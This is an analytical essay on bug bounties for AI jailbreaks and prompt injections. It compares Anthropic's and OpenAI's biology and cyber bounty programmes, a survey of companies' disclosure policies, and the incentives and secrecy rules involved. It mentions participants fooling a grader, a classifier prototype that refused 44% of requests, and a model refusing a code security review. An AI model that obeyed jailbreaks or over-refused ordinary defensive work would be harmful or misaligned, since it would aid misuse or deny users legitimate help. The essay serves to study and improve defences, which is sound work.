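Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but do not identify the experts in the footnote. AISI had also attacked earlier prototypes. Government testers are salaried, so they are paid even if they search for weeks and find nothing, whereas a bounty hunter would earn nothing for the same work.

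### Why a narrow target helps

Anthropic's continuing private bounty is narrower still. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). A bounty for "making the model unsafe" would be much harder to run, because people disagree about whether a rude joke or a one-sided political answer is unsafe, and a developer who paid for every such answer would never run out of claims. With a fixed list of questions, a developer can say in advance what counts as a break, as the organisers of cryptographic competitions do. The comparison is imperfect because a grader has to judge how much detail an answer contains, and some participants fooled the grader.

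A narrow topic also makes repair easier. A classifier that recognises detailed weapons instructions can block many differently worded jailbreaks at once, much like Majumdar and Chavan's patch regions. It can be strict about a few subjects while leaving the model useful for everything else, although the prototype's 44% refusal rate shows that even a narrow classifier can block too much.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they worried most about people without scientific training, who would need accurate help at many stages and couldn't check the answers. They illustrated this with a process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten steps and each needs a detailed answer, the chance of completing it is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

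This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but in the first bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. The calculation also has little bearing on an expert who is missing only one step. A jailbreak that answers one question may be enough for that expert, but a bounty for universal jailbreaks pays little or nothing for it.

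Computer security is a less convenient target because defenders and attackers often ask for the same help. In June 2026, the American government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a report of a jailbreak, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* quotes Katie Moussouris, a founder of early bug bounty programmes who says she was the only outside expert to read the report. She says Fable 5 refused to review some code for security flaws but repaired it when the testers asked. She considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that there was a jailbreak.

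Fable later returned with stronger protections and a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock its hacking skills. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, describes how Anthropic grades the reports. The company considers how widely known a method is, how easily someone could build it into a tool, and how many kinds of request it unlocks. These criteria can rank jailbreaks by severity, but people must first agree that an answer was harmful.

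### OpenAI's two kinds of bounty

OpenAI has also offered bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology, one for its ChatGPT agent and another, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), for GPT-5. Both offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had the same top prize but used five questions instead of ten.

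In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI may have raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, because it valued them more, or because too few skilled people had applied. The announcement does not give the number of participants or any results, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

When a prize goes only to the first finder, someone who discovers a different universal jailbreak a day later has no financial reason to report it, unless OpenAI chooses to pay a smaller award. Anthropic avoids this problem by promising to pay for each new universal jailbreak, but the company decides what is new.

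OpenAI also has a public safety bounty for reports of AI misuse that does not count as an ordinary security flaw. It covers prompt injections that take control of an agent, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account bans and similar controls. It excludes jailbreaks and problems that are widely known or easy to find, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

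An attack on an agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This makes triage much easier, because an employee who tries such an attack five times has at least a 97% chance of seeing it work, compared with 23% for an attack that works one time in 20. But a criminal who sends the weaker attack to 10,000 assistants can expect about 500 successes. So the rule gives researchers no reason to report some attacks that criminals would find well worth using.

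### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how AI companies treat flaw reports from outsiders. The researchers took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found that 40% offered rewards, another 16% had formal rules for reports but no rewards, and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws.

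The researchers then recorded which AI flaws the companies explicitly accepted or excluded:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extracting the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

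These counts are small, and a company whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy but had repaired a flaw that let an attacker run programs through a prompt injection. The study also ends in August 2025, when Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among the companies that accepted reports of AI flaws through a separate channel without paying for them. OpenAI has since introduced a safety bounty that pays for such reports.

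Companies pay for reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own intellectual property, and mostly exclude jailbreaks, whose victims are usually outsiders. This is roughly what the economics of externalities would predict. Hallucinations are an exception, because they often harm the customer and companies still exclude them. The flaws that companies pay for are also easier to define and repair, which may explain as much of the pattern as who bears the loss.

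Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, include that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete prevention may be infeasible. The first reason doesn't account for anyone the user harms after the session ends. Google doesn't ignore all flaws of this kind, though. It has a separate reward programme for abuse of its products, which rates reports by their probable impact and likelihood.

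Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty, which covers its infrastructure and code. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme on HackerOne and directed reports to the bounty on the same platform. It asks people who find jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations to email a separate address, and pays for jailbreaks through the specialised programmes.

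### What exclusion does to the search

If a company pays for data leaks but not jailbreaks, a skilled researcher who needs the money will look for data leaks. Suppose a week's work gives either a 10% chance of finding a leak worth $10,000 or a 50% chance of finding a jailbreak worth nothing. The researcher can expect to earn $1,000 on average from the first search and nothing from the second, even though the second is five times as likely to succeed. The company then receives fewer jailbreak reports and may mistake this for evidence that its model is secure.

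Some people will look for jailbreaks without being paid. Reports to curl doubled after it stopped paying, and finding a jailbreak for a famous model can earn someone a reputation. But a person who wants recognition has a reason to publish the jailbreak, which also makes it available to criminals. In the model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, an expert's effort depends on the bounty plus the value of recognition. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty removes the payment, while a private bounty with a secrecy agreement removes most of the recognition. If the lost recognition is worth $10,000 to a researcher, the private bounty has to pay $10,000 more to attract the same effort.

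Paying for every jailbreak would create a different problem, because a finder can reword one idea many times. At $1,000 for each working variant, a developer could spend $1 million on 1,000 versions of the same idea. OpenAI's safety bounty offers a sensible compromise. Beyond the listed categories, OpenAI may pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This gives researchers a reason to look for weaknesses that the company can repair, but the weaknesses that are hardest to repair still have no buyer.

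### Terms set by the buyer

In all these programmes, the company that pays for a jailbreak also sets the price, writes the rules, judges the result and decides who may hear about it. Anthropic, for example, awards bounties in its biology programme at its sole discretion. Researchers who disagree with a decision can rarely sell the finding to someone else, because most other lawful buyers want jailbreaks of their own models, and selling to criminals is a poor alternative for someone who searched to prevent harm.

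The company also has limited reason to offer a high price because, as Zhou and Hui's model implies, it will not pay more than it expects to lose if someone misuses the flaw. If a jailbreak would cost the company $200,000 but cause an expected $5 million of harm to outsiders, a reward above $200,000 would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. The actual rewards of $35,000 and $50,000 may be well below what the companies would lose, so the shortfall could be even larger.

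Governments can change this calculation by making the company bear more of the loss. A reported jailbreak became very expensive for Anthropic when it had to withdraw Fable 5, and a bounty for such jailbreaks followed within weeks. This fits Zhou and Hui's prediction that penalties make companies offer better rewards, but it is one case, and Anthropic was already running jailbreak bounties. If Moussouris is right, the government also punished the company for a model that was helping defenders, which could push developers to make their models refuse more legitimate requests.

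Secrecy rules give the company further control. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part, but they may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biology programme.

Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret. A working jailbreak for biological weapons could be dangerous if published, and so could the test questions. That reason is weaker once a developer has blocked the jailbreak, unless it still works on other companies' models, and it hardly applies to the number of participants, hours and successful breaks. Anthropic has published many such figures without revealing a working attack.

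The risk to other models is also a reason to share more information privately. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models. If jailbreaks transfer as readily, other developers need a warning, but a finder who has signed a secrecy agreement cannot warn them without permission.

### Protection for people who report

A researcher who attacks a model without permission may break the developer's terms of use, and risks losing an account or facing legal action. A company can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who follow its research rules. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. This may be because companies with more developed security programmes are more likely both to mention AI flaws and to offer a safe harbour.

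Such a promise can still leave much to the company's discretion. On HackerOne, Anthropic reserves the sole right to decide whether a researcher has acted in good faith. A researcher who finds something embarrassing to the company may not want to rely on its judgement.

Piao and colleagues note that critics of these arrangements have called for standard reports, legal protection and a way to pass warnings between companies. Passing on warnings matters because many AI products run on another company's model. Someone who finds a flaw in a travel-booking assistant may not know which model it uses, and the firm that sells the assistant may be unable to repair that model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such firms forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers where to send them.

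A shared private channel would address developers' worry about publishing dangerous details, since the recipients would already be responsible for protecting similar models, but it would not solve the problems of repair and free-riding. Legal protection is easier to provide because a company could promise not to sue people who report jailbreaks even if it excluded jailbreaks from its bounty and didn't promise to fix them.
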